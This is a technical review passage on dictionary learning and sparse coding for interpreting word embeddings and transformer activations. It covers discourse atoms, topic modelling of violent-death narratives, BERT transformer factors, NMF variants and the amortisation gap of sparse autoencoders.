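The theorems are about static embeddings, but even in a transformer, the vectors for the two senses of "bank" have much in common. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested whether a shared word or a shared meaning causes more overlap. They compared the activity of hidden units in nine transformers for pairs of sentences containing either the same word with different meanings or two synonyms. The same word consistently produced more overlap than synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

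A sum of senses may therefore be incomplete for contextual embeddings, which might also need a term for the word itself. It is less clear whether the network's layers create this term. Ait Hou and Hwa measured the extra overlap from a shared word as a fraction of the difference in overlap between sentences that share both word and meaning and sentences that share neither. They reasoned that if this fraction was higher in the hidden units than in the token embeddings (the static vectors a transformer starts from), the overlap could not come from those embeddings alone. The fraction was 0.71 to 0.88 in the token embeddings, but in GPT-2's hidden units it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. By this criterion, the overlap could well come from the token embeddings, although Ait Hou and Hwa conclude the opposite.

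Ait Hou and Hwa also examined sparse autoencoders. Of the features active on ambiguous words, 18% to 36% responded about equally to both senses, and they interpret these features as detecting the word's form. Their main example of such a feature doesn't fit this interpretation. It responded to 232 different ambiguous words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word.

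### Why the sum alone does not reveal the senses

Knowing that a vector is a weighted sum does not tell us which vectors were summed, even if we know the weights. For example, (3, 1) equals 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4), but it also equals 0.75 × (3, 0) + 0.25 × (3, 4). Infinitely many other pairs give the same result with these weights.

Arora and colleagues narrow the choice by considering other words. If the corpus contains passages about clothing, the discourse vector for those passages should make "shoe", "jacket" and the garment sense of "tie" likely, so it should have a high inner product with all three. That vector can then stand in for v(tie₁). If "goalless" is at (0, 3) and "shoe" is at (2, 0), the directions of (4, 0) and (0, 4) reproduce "goalless" and "shoe" with one term each and "tie" with two. With the directions of (3, 0) and (3, 4), "goalless" would need two terms, one of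 them negative.

Finding such directions is the dictionary learning problem from the previous section, with at most k atoms per word and m atoms in all. Arora and colleagues solved it with K-SVD and called the resulting directions atoms of discourse, or discourse atoms. Keeping m far below the number of words forces different words to share atoms. An atom represents a small region more than an exact point, since two discourse vectors look similar to a reader when their inner product exceeds 0.85 and quite different when it is below 0.5.

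Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional SN vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and k = 5 atoms per word. They chose the number of atoms by checking how much dictionaries from different random starts overlapped. Allowing more atoms per word mostly added noise. If a word's atoms are fairly different from one another, the squares of its coefficients sum to roughly the squared length of its vector. For a vector of length one, five equal coefficients would therefore be about 0.45 each, and twenty would be about 0.22 each. Letting k vary between words, for example by frequency, gave no clear improvement.

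They discarded about 100 atoms that either appeared in the codes of very many words or had no words nearby. They suspect that these atoms account for co-occurrences the model can't explain, such as those due to grammar. Most coefficients were positive, although the method didn't require it. They attribute this to a word being better described by the discourses in which it appears than by those in which it doesn't.

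### The atoms of "tie" and "spring"

These are the five atoms for each word, with three of the words nearest to each atom:

| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

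Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last one or two atoms are often wrong, such as the opera atom for "tie". Atoms also don't match senses one to one. Two of the atoms for "tie" are about sport, and three of those for "spring" are about the season.

Atoms resemble topics. One covers social media ("instagram", "twitter"), another horse racing ("thoroughbred", "filly") and another cell biology ("membrane", "mitochondria"). Arora and colleagues attribute the resemblance to their formula for p(w | c), which is related to a log-linear topic model that Mnih and Hinton published in 2007. They describe sparse coding of word vectors as a linear-algebra alternative to topic modelling that produces fairly fine-grained topics. A word's coefficients correspond to its topic probabilities in LDA, p(k | w), because by Theorem 2 the coefficient on an atom should be roughly proportional to how often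 the word has that atom's sense.

Atoms are still much coarser than dictionary senses. A follow-up paper, *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (Khodak, Risteski and colleagues, 2017), notes that WordNet has far more than 2,000 senses, but that atoms become repetitive when there are more than a few thousand of them. The paper therefore represents a sense by a word and an atom together. A greedy program starts from the word and adds other words one at a time, looking for a cluster whose members are close to one another, to the original word and to the atom. For "fox", it separated the television channel Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox.

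Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) object in *xSense* that a reader still has to infer an atom's meaning from the nearest words. They trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors and noted that its decoder plays the same role as the discourse atoms. They then added a network that writes a dictionary definition for a word in a given sentence. Its definitions overlapped more with the real ones than the best earlier system's did, with a BLEU score of 40.0 against 33.8. For words absent from training, the same version's lead shrank to 12.4 against 12.0.

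### Sorting texts by sense

To find which sense a text uses, Arora and colleagues combine the word's code with the context. For atom a, word w and context c, they assume that the word and the context are independent given the atom, which leads to

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) · p(a | c) / p(a).

The word's coefficients give p(a | w), and exp(a · c) approximates p(a | c), where c is now the SIF vector of the context. The estimate of p(a) comes from random contexts. Suppose "tie" has weights of 0.6 for clothing and 0.4 for matches, both atoms are equally common, and the context vector's inner products with them are 0.5 and 2. The products are 0.6 × e^0.5 = 0.99 and 0.4 × e² = 2.96, so the match sense has a probability of 0.75. The word's vector in this context is the average of its atoms, weighted by these probabilities.

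They clustered these vectors with k-means on the SemEval-2010 task, which provides about 40 texts for each ambiguous word. The comparison includes the clustering method of Mu, Bhat and Viswanath and two methods that learn several vectors per word, by Huang and colleagues (2012) and Neelakantan and colleagues (2014).

| Method | Groups | F-score | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | | 38.05 | 10.60 |
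| Neelakantan and colleagues | | 47.26 | 9.00 |
| Mu, Bhat and Viswanath | 2 | 57.14 | 7.30 |
| | 5 | 44.07 | 14.50 |
| Discourse atoms | 2 | 58.55 | 6.1 |
| | 3 | 55.75 | 7.4 |
| | 4 | 51.85 | 9.9 |
| | 5 | 46.38 | 11.5 |

On both F-score and V-measure, the atoms outperform the method of Neelakantan and colleagues when four groups are used, and that of Huang and colleagues when five are used. Compared with the method of Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, they have a higher F-score but a lower V-measure with both two and five groups. Arora and colleagues state the two-group result the other way round in their text. The atom method has no clear lead, but unlike methods that learn several vectors per word, it works on already trained vectors and needs no retraining.

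The results were similar on about 2,000 word pairs whose similarity people had rated in context. The correlation with the ratings was 0.652 for the atoms, 0.622 for ordinary skip-gram vectors and 0.657 for Huang and colleagues' method.

### The police-lineup test

Arora and colleagues also devised a test called the "police lineup", modelled on word intrusion, that both people and programs can take. They chose 200 ambiguous words with 704 WordNet senses in total, and college students described each sense with eight related words. The test-taker sees a word and a set of candidate senses and must pick the ones that belong to the word. For "bat", the right candidates include "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark", and a wrong one starts with "whereby legal court law".

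The program collects the atoms of the word and its inflected forms, such as plurals. It scores each candidate sense by adding its similarity to an atom and its similarity to the word's own vector, then subtracting the sense's average similarity to all atoms and to all words. The subtraction keeps senses described with widely used words from always scoring highest. The program selects the two best senses for each atom and returns those with the highest scores overall.

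With 20 candidates and four answers per word, 65% of the program's answers were right (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random choices would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. The program did about as well as graduate students who were non-native speakers with seven to ten years of English. With GloVe instead of SN vectors, precision was 2.3 points lower and recall 5.8 points lower.

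Part of the score, though, reflects ordinary word similarity rather than the atoms. Arora and colleagues added the word's own vector because they found the atoms too coarse to tell WordNet senses apart.

### Atoms as topics of a corpus

Arora and colleagues estimated that the discourse at a typical point in a text combines three or four atoms, but left the analysis of texts to future work. In *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (2022), Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues developed a method for this analysis, Discourse Atom Topic Modeling. They applied the method to reports in the National Violent Death Reporting System, a database of the US Centers for Disease Control. The data covered 307,249 deaths from 2003 to 2017, mostly suicides and homicides. For most deaths, public health workers had summarised the findings of the police, the medical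 examiner or both, producing 568,262 narratives in total.

The method trains word2vec on the corpus, then applies K-SVD to the word vectors. Substituting an atom for the discourse vector c in the formula for p(w | c) gives a probability distribution over words. The embedded topic model uses the same formula but fits its topic vectors to documents, whereas this method derives its atoms from the word vectors alone. To name a topic, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues read the 25 terms with the highest cosine similarity to the atom. These may not be the most probable terms, because the inner product in the formula also depends on the length of each word vector.

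To find the topics of a narrative, the program works backwards from words to the discourse vector:

1. Add up the vectors of a window of ten terms, using SIF weights.
2. Remove the component along the direction in which the sums vary most across the corpus. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues interpret this direction as the context common to all the narratives.
3. Assign the window to the atom with the highest cosine to the remaining vector.
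4. Slide the window along the text and repeat.

The result is a sequence of topics, whose proportions form a topic mixture. For their statistical analysis, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues recorded only whether each topic occurred in a death's narratives. The method assigns each window a single topic, so it drops any other atoms that contribute to that window.

### Choosing 225 topics

In a preprint of the same title, Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2021) describe how they chose the settings. Each word vector had 200 dimensions and could use up to five atoms. They tried dictionaries of 15 to 2,000 atoms and compared them on three measures. Coherence was the average cosine similarity between the top 25 words of a topic, and diversity was the proportion of distinct words among all the top-25 lists. R² was the share of the variation in the word vectors that the sparse sums reproduced.

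With more than about 225 atoms, diversity fell quickly and R² rose only slowly. The 225-atom dictionary had a coherence of 0.58, a diversity of 0.94 and an R² of 0.63. Common words such as "the" made LDA topics unreadable and had to be removed first, but this step was not necessary for the atoms. Even with those words removed, a 100-topic LDA model of the narratives had a coherence of 0.18 and a diversity of 0.49.

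As with Gaussian LDA, the coherence scores favour the atoms, here because the scores are higher when a topic's words have similar vectors. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues say that their method finds different topics from LDA, which produces broad themes while the atoms are more specific. They don't claim that their method is better in general.

Some of those specific topics are not in the database's standard categories. One contains words for causes ("sparked", "triggered", "culminated"), and another is about preparing for death ("deeds", "prepaid_funeral", "pawning"). A third describes an apparently normal day ("everything_seemed_fine", "ran_errands", "ate_breakfast"). The underscores mark phrases that the program treats as single terms. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues labeled the topics themselves and did not report a word-intrusion test.

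### Gender in the narratives

Atoms lie in the same space as words, so researchers can compare them with other directions in that space. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues subtracted the average vector of words such as "man" and "his" from that of words such as "woman" and "hers", then measured each atom's cosine similarity with the difference. The most masculine topics were the military, rural outdoor areas, and rifles and shotguns. The most feminine were sedative and pain medications, poisoning, and children.

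These cosines agreed well with how much more often each topic occurred in narratives about female victims than in those about male victims (rank correlation 0.69). Some agreement is expected because the word vectors come from the same narratives. Reports about women use "she" and "her" more often, and word2vec moves the other terms in those reports closer to those pronouns. The correlation is therefore more a check on the gender direction than an independent finding about violent deaths.

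A regression on 272,964 deaths used the victims' recorded sex instead, controlling for race, age, manner of death, number of victims and narrative length. The odds of mentioning the rifles and shotguns topic were 0.49 times as high in women's narratives as in men's, and the odds of mentioning the sedative and pain medications topic were 2.52 times as high. The medication topic was also more common in deaths of undetermined intent than in suicides, with an odds ratio of 2.01. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues connect this with earlier research suggesting that many undetermined drug deaths are uncounted suicides.

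In *Talk of Family* (2024), Hardie, Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues applied the method to 1,396 interviews from the American Voices Project, a national survey. Two researchers labelled the topics independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Three of the 75 topics in a first model were about family, and people without a college degree talked about family more than graduates did.

In a second analysis, Hardie and colleagues fitted 200 topics and calculated the cosine between each interview line and each topic, so a line could be about several topics at once. Lines about family also tended to be about health, work, religion or criminal justice, and this overlap did not differ detectably by education. They read random samples of the lines and found that people often described managing jobs or health insurance for their family's sake.

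## Dictionaries for sentence embeddings and transformer hidden states

With static embeddings, researchers can fit a dictionary to the vectors of the whole vocabulary. A network that processes sentences or images computes a new vector for every input, so researchers first run it on a large sample of inputs and collect the vectors. They then interpret each atom by looking at the inputs whose codes use it most, rather than by listing the nearest words.

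### Faces and captions

*Decoding The Thought Vector* (Goh, 2016) applies dictionary learning to two networks, each with an encoder that compresses an input into one vector and a decoder that turns that vector into an output. Earlier experiments had found meaningful directions in the space of such vectors. For example, averaging the vectors of several smiling faces gives a vector that adds a smile to other faces. Goh conjectured that each vector is a sum of a few such directions, and looked for them with K-SVD and orthogonal matching pursuit.

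The first network reproduces photographs of faces. Goh found atoms for head angle, lighting, facial hair, expression and face shape, and many for hair and foreheads. Since the decoder can turn any vector into a picture, Goh could add an atom to a face's vector and see what changed. This check isn't possible with static word vectors because they have no decoder.

The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for photographs. It captioned a picture that included some Lego figures as "a group of four different types of computer equipment". The code for the picture's vector had an atom for keyboards and another that Goh labelled "skateboarder", which apparently represented the figures. The encoder had therefore represented them, though incorrectly, and the decoder left them out of the caption. When Goh combined an atom for statues with one for snowboarding, the decoder wrote about a statue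 of a man riding a horse. Goh suggests that the training captions included none about a statue on a snowboard.

Most coefficients for NeuralTalk2 were positive, whereas the atoms for faces worked with both positive and negative coefficients. Goh attributes this to an activation function that removes negative values from the captioning network's vector. Goh leaves open whether sparse coding is the true model of these vectors or only an approximation, and whether the structure comes from the data or from the network's design.

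### Sentence autoencoders

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, trained recurrent networks to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce the sentence. They used more than 600,000 captions of photographs and more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue, and compared three ways to get sparse vectors:

1. K-SVD, applied to the 500-dimensional vectors of a finished network, with 2,000 atoms and at most k per sentence.
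2. A k-Sparse layer inside the network, which keeps the k largest numbers in the vector and sets the rest to zero. The network trains with this layer in place.
3. A Sparsemax layer, which replaces the vector with the nearest set of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It turns (1, 0.6, −0.2) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), for example.

They scored each dimension automatically by averaging the similarity between its ten highest-ranked sentences. The table uses a similarity measure based on word2vec distances, and scores closer to zero are better. Random pairs of sentences score −3.12 for captions and −2.06 for dialogue. The last three columns give the percentage accuracy of a logistic regression on vectors from the dialogue networks.

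| Vectors | Coherence, captions | Coherence, dialogue | Sentiment | Question type | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | −3.00 | −1.85 | 60.63 | 77.60 | 75.50 |
| K-SVD, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.88 | 57.33 | 70.20 | 59.71 |
| k-Sparse, k = 15 | −2.86 | −1.76 | 62.16 | 76.80 | 72.50 |
| Sparsemax, strongest setting | −3.25 | −2.01 | 54.53 | 61.40 | 63.02 |

Trifonov and colleagues conclude that sparse vectors are easier to interpret, and that training the network with sparsity works better than adding it afterwards. The dialogue results support training with sparsity, but the two methods tie on captions. The interpretability gain from K-SVD also depends on the data, because on dialogue its atoms were no more coherent than the dense network's coordinates.

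K-SVD also scored below the dense vectors on all eleven tasks tested, for every k from 15 to 100. By contrast, Faruqui and colleagues found that sparse codes of word vectors helped classifiers. Lost information is unlikely to fully explain K-SVD's lower scores, since allowing 100 atoms per sentence instead of 15 hardly helped.

The k-Sparse network did better on these tasks, but it is a different network, so its readable dimensions, such as one for captions about things lying on top of other things, don't explain what the dense network's vectors contain. It also makes more mistakes when it reproduces sentences, such as turning an open box "containing four cucumbers" into one that "makes delicious doughnuts".

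### One dictionary for BERT's layers

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied dictionary learning to the hidden states of 12-layer BERT, which computes a 768-dimensional vector for each token at each layer. They left the model's weights unchanged.

They fitted a single dictionary to vectors from different layers. Their reason is the skip connections in a transformer, which add each block's output to its input instead of replacing it. After l blocks, the vector is roughly

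y⁽ˡ⁾ = y⁽⁰⁾ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₗ,

where uᵢ is the update from block i. Suppose a token starts as 2a, the first block adds 1.5b, and the second adds c − 0.5a. The token's successive vectors are 2a, 2a + 1.5b and 1.5a + 1.5b + c. A dictionary with atoms a, b and c gives all of them sparse codes, and the coefficients show a fading while c appears late. Separate dictionaries might represent the same meaning by slightly different atoms at each layer, which would make this comparison harder. The sum is only approximate for BERT, because BERT also normalises the vector after each addition.

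Yun and colleagues found the codes with the same L1 objective and non-negative coefficients that Zhang and colleagues had used for static word vectors. They call the atoms transformer factors. They set λ to 0.27, encoded each batch of 200 embeddings with 1,000 steps of FISTA, and then updated the dictionary once. The 200,000 updates took about two days on one GPU, compared with two to three hours for the static vectors.

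They wanted each word in the vocabulary to have the same influence on the dictionary, so they weighted each embedding by the inverse of its token's frequency f. Their printed formula applies the weights to the codes, where the matrix sizes don't match. They probably meant to multiply each embedding's squared error by 1/f, so that a word that occurs 100 times as often as another has 1/100 of the weight at each occurrence.

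They describe the dictionary as typically overcomplete, but readers can browse only 532 factors online, fewer than the 768 dimensions. Either this dictionary was not overcomplete or the online collection omits some factors. The example sentences, about bands, warships and football seasons, look like Wikipedia text. The blogger credwood writes in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the training in practice used every other layer, which fits the even-numbered layers in the published examples.

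### How to read a transformer factor

To interpret a factor, Yun and colleagues read the tokens with the largest coefficients for it, along with the surrounding text. To see where in the network the factor matters, they scored its importance at each layer as the mean of its 1,000 largest coefficients there. They called a factor low-level if its score peaked in the early layers. Factors whose scores peaked after layer 6 were mid-level or high-level, and Yun and colleagues distinguished the two by reading the examples.

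The scores changed smoothly from layer to layer, while the same calculation for BERT's individual coordinates showed no clear pattern. Yun and colleagues infer that BERT carries early information to the end with gradually decreasing weight and builds abstract information slowly.

A factor may respond to a token because of distant words. To find those words, Yun and colleagues used LIME, which repeatedly replaces random tokens with an unknown-word marker, reruns BERT and records the factor's new coefficient. LIME then fits a linear regression that predicts the coefficient based on which tokens remain, with versions closer to the original counting more. Removing a token with a large positive regression weight lowers the factor's coefficient.

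### Low-level factors and the word "left"

Yun and colleagues found that low-level factors usually represent one sense of a word. Factor 30, for example, represents "left" as a verb, as in "all of the federal troops had left". At layer 0, its strongest examples also included left hands and left-wing politics, but by layer 4 they all used the verb.

To measure this, they took the sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, in which annotators had marked each word's part of speech. They then used logistic regression to classify each "left" as a verb or another part of speech, using only the coefficient of factor 30 at layer 4.

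| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuned to tag parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Coefficient of factor 30 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

One number from an early layer is thus nearly enough to recognise the verb "left". This doesn't make the factor a better tagger than fine-tuned BERT, because the two taggers label every word in a sentence, while the logistic regression classifies only "left" and learns its threshold from labels for that word. Yun and colleagues also chose the factor after seeing that it responded to the verb. They did not report how many other ambiguous words have a factor that works equally well.

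Their own examples suggest that some factors mix different uses of a word. They describe factor 16 as "park" used as a person's name, but only six of the 15 examples they list are about people called Park. Others are about the band Linkin Park, a theme park and Central Park Zoo. The examples for factor 33, "light" as something that makes things visible, include a "light-brown" car and pirates shown "in a sympathetic light". In the published version, Yun and colleagues call the car example a rare exception.

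### Mid-level factors and sentence patterns

To check ten mid-level factors, Yun and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the largest coefficients for each factor at a layer and counted how many fitted the factor's description. The table gives the percentages.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in brackets, "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
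| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Doing something again or renewing it | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Consecutive years, as in "the 2005–06 season" | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Describing someone by name and career | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Time span in years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
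| List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| US place in the form "city, state" | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |

At layer 10, the description fits more than 95% of the top tokens for eight of the ten factors. The unit-conversion factor responds to brackets and numbers in general at layers 4 and 6, such as brackets around an actor's name after a role, and responds specifically to conversions only at later layers.

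These percentages show how often the strongest activations fit a description. They don't show how many unit conversions in the text activate the factor, or what its weaker activations mean. Yun and colleagues also selected the ten factors, and they built the website partly so that readers could look at others and judge whether the selection was fair.

They tested one more factor, labelled "consecutive adjectives", on sentences written for the purpose. The original sentence describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", and the factor has a coefficient of 9.5. These changes produced lower values:

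- Other positive adjectives: 9.2
- Negative adjectives: 8.2
- The first adjectives removed, leaving "thrilling" and "silly": 7.8
- Neutral words such as "natural" and "electronic": 6.2
- Most adjectives replaced by the unknown-word marker: 5.3

An unrelated sentence scored 0. Yun and colleagues say the test confirms their label, but the label doesn't explain why a list of neutral adjectives scores lower than a sentence with most of the list removed. The factor seems to respond to the language of reviews as well as to the grammatical pattern. The corpus examples that activate it most strongly are also mostly reviews, so they could not distinguish between the two explanations on their own.

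### High-level factors

High-level factors depend on longer stretches of text. Factor 297 responds to repetition at layer 10, regardless of which words are repeated. One of its top examples contains "can't get you out of my head" twice. Factor 322 responds to the beginnings of biographies, and LIME gives high weights to the name, date of birth, family relations and career. The evidence for these factors consists of examples and LIME weights, with no match percentages.

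These experiments all change or select the input and observe a coefficient, without changing the coefficient inside BERT to see whether the predictions change. They therefore show that the hidden states contain the information in a readable form, but not that BERT uses it.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Another line of work, which started with image networks, uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. This suits many image networks because their activation functions set negative values to zero. Olah and colleagues used NMF in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) to summarise an image network's many neurons as a few groups.

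Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use it to explain why a network assigns images to a class:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong, and cut crops from them.
2. Record the network's activations for each crop as a row of a matrix A.
3. Minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0. The columns of W are the concepts, and each row of U is the code of one crop.
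4. Vary the concepts' coefficients and measure how much the network's output changes. The most important concepts are those with the largest effect.

For the class "chain saw", the concepts included the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation and a pair of jeans. The network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. According to CRAFT, the main reasons were the concepts of dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people with shovels.

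There are far fewer concepts than neurons, so the dictionary is not overcomplete. If a concept seems to mix several things, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that use it most and factor their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged those things. They also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output, and CRAFT improved on earlier methods in two of three scenarios.

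Transformer activations can be negative, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that preprocessing them for NMF may distort the space. For example, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but adding one to every coordinate makes them (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles.

Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) avoids this by requiring only the codes to be non-negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies it to models that process both images and text, with an L1 penalty on the codes. The penalty makes the encoding problem the same as Yun and colleagues', apart from constant factors. The two methods are therefore almost the same, although semi-NMF usually has fewer components.

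### Groups of neurons in a transformer

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF inside the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately. An MLP computes a list of neuron activations a and then adds up output directions v, one per neuron:

MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The method approximates a matrix A of activations for many tokens by ZY, with Y ≥ 0. Each column of Z is an atom, a pattern of neurons that are active together, and each column of Y is the code of one token. The algorithm alternates between solving for Z by least squares and multiplying each entry of Y by a non-negative factor, which keeps Y non-negative. It also keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z. This makes the atoms sparse, whereas Yun and colleagues made the codes sparse.

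As a result, each component corresponds to a small group of neurons. Replacing the activations in the formula above with a column of Z gives the direction that the group adds to the token's vector. The rows of Y show which tokens contributed to each component.

Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 to 400 components to layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the components with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the detection test, a language model describes a component from its strongest examples, then writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Each sentence is assigned the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activations. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the average for fitting sentences and the average for neutral ones, so averages of 0.30 and 0.15 give ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

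More than 75% of the components had positive scores. On the whole, they did about as well as large public SAEs or better, and they outperformed SAEs with the same number of features trained on the same data. The comparison with the public SAEs depends partly on their descriptions, which came from a separate database. The SAEs trained on the same data avoid this problem, but SAEs normally have far more features and training data than these did.

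Shafran and colleagues used a steering test to address the causal question that Yun and colleagues had left open. They amplified a component while the model continued the words "I think that", and generated eight continuations for each combination of seven strengths and two signs. A language model rated how well the continuations expressed the component's description and how fluent they were, and the researchers kept the best result for each component. Semi-NMF did better than both the public SAEs and a supervised baseline that uses the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. Keeping only the best of 14 combinations makes the scores higher than those of a typical intervention.

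A second round of semi-NMF, applied to the components, combined narrow ones into broader ones, such as JavaScript and Python into programming. The components for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some neurons of its own.

So far, the evidence for semi-NMF's advantage over SAEs comes from comparisons with a few hundred components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive in small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

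## Sparse autoencoders: a trained encoder in place of the solver

Matching pursuit and FISTA run a new search for every embedding they encode. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead computes the code with a trained encoder, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights, adds a bias to each result and sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up atoms to rebuild the embedding, as in dictionary learning.

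### The encoder and the loss

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) defines the code x and the reconstruction ŷ of an embedding y as

x = ReLU(W(y − c) + b),

ŷ = Dx + c.

W is the encoder's weight matrix, b holds one bias per atom, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network subtracts the vector c from its input and adds it back to its output. The columns of D are again the atoms, and a feature is an atom together with its activation xⱼ.

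The training objective is almost the same as before:

- Dictionary learning: minimise Σᵢ (‖yᵢ − Dxᵢ‖² + λ‖xᵢ‖₁) over D and all the codes xᵢ.
- SAE: minimise Σᵢ (‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² + λ‖xᵢ‖₁) over D, W, b and c.

Dictionary learning can set each embedding's code freely, whereas an SAE computes every code with the same W, b and c. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion embeddings of 512 dimensions. With 4,096 atoms, dictionary learning would have 33 trillion coefficients to fit, while the SAE's encoder has about 2.1 million weights. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so training has no alternating steps.

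*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists two popular ways to make the code sparse. One is ReLU with the L1 penalty, as above. The other is a top-k rule, which keeps only the k largest activations and needs no penalty.

### Two vectors and three atoms

The earlier example had the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (2.2, 1.6) = 1 × d₁ + 2 × d₃. Suppose an SAE has tied weights, meaning that its encoder uses the atoms as weights (W = Dᵀ), and that c is zero and every bias is −1.6. The inner products of the vector with the atoms are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, so the activations are 0.6, 0 and 1.0. The right atoms are active, but their activations are too small, and the reconstruction (1.2, 0.8) is only about half as long as the original vector.

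The vector (1.8, 2.4) is exactly 3 × d₃. Its inner products with the atoms are 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, which give activations of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4. The code therefore has three active atoms, although d₃ alone would be enough. Matching pursuit would pick d₃, subtract its contribution and leave a residual of zero. The encoder has no subtraction step, so d₁ and d₂ become active only because they overlap with d₃.

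A different shared bias doesn't help. Switching off d₂ for the second vector requires a bias of −2.4 or lower, but that would also switch off d₁ for the first vector, since its inner product with that vector is only 2.2. Untied weights and separate biases can fix this pair of vectors, but not every set. Suppose the third feature should be off for (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), which can all be reconstructed without d₃. Before the ReLU, the feature's value is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so if it is zero or negative at all three corners of a triangle, it is zero or negative everywhere inside. The atom d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) lies inside this triangle, so the feature would be off even for its own atom.

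### The amortisation gap

In statistics, amortised inference means using a trained function instead of a separate calculation for each item. The function takes a lot of computation to train but little to apply to each item. Its answers may be worse than a solver's, and the difference is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every embedding.

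One way to measure the gap is to compare objective values with the dictionary fixed. With ½‖y − Dx‖² + 0.2 Σⱼ |xⱼ|, the objective from the ISTA example, the results are:

| Vector | SAE code | Objective | Best code | Objective | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0, 1.0) | 1.140 | (0.875, 0, 1.875) | 0.575 | 0.565 |
| (1.8, 2.4) | (0.2, 0.8, 1.4) | 0.884 | (0, 0, 2.8) | 0.580 | 0.304 |

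The gap in the objective is larger for the first vector, even though the SAE picked the right atoms for it and the wrong ones for the second. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has identified the correct active features.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity must have a non-zero gap. The proof assumes that embeddings are sums of up to K of N atoms, with K at least two, and that the space has fewer than N dimensions but enough for a solver to recover the codes. The gap exists because the code has N entries, but before the nonlinearity they can vary in only as many independent directions as the embedding has dimensions.

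The theorem covers all possible sparse codes, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict earlier guarantees for particular distributions of data. It also doesn't establish how large the gap is for a real model's embeddings.

In return, the encoder is much faster than a solver. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an ordinary SAE's trained encoder processed vectors about 11,000 times faster than orthogonal matching pursuit. A compromise is to train the SAE as usual, then keep its dictionary but replace the encoder with a solver for the embeddings of interest. O'Neill and colleagues call this inference-time optimisation.

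### SPINE, an early SAE for word vectors

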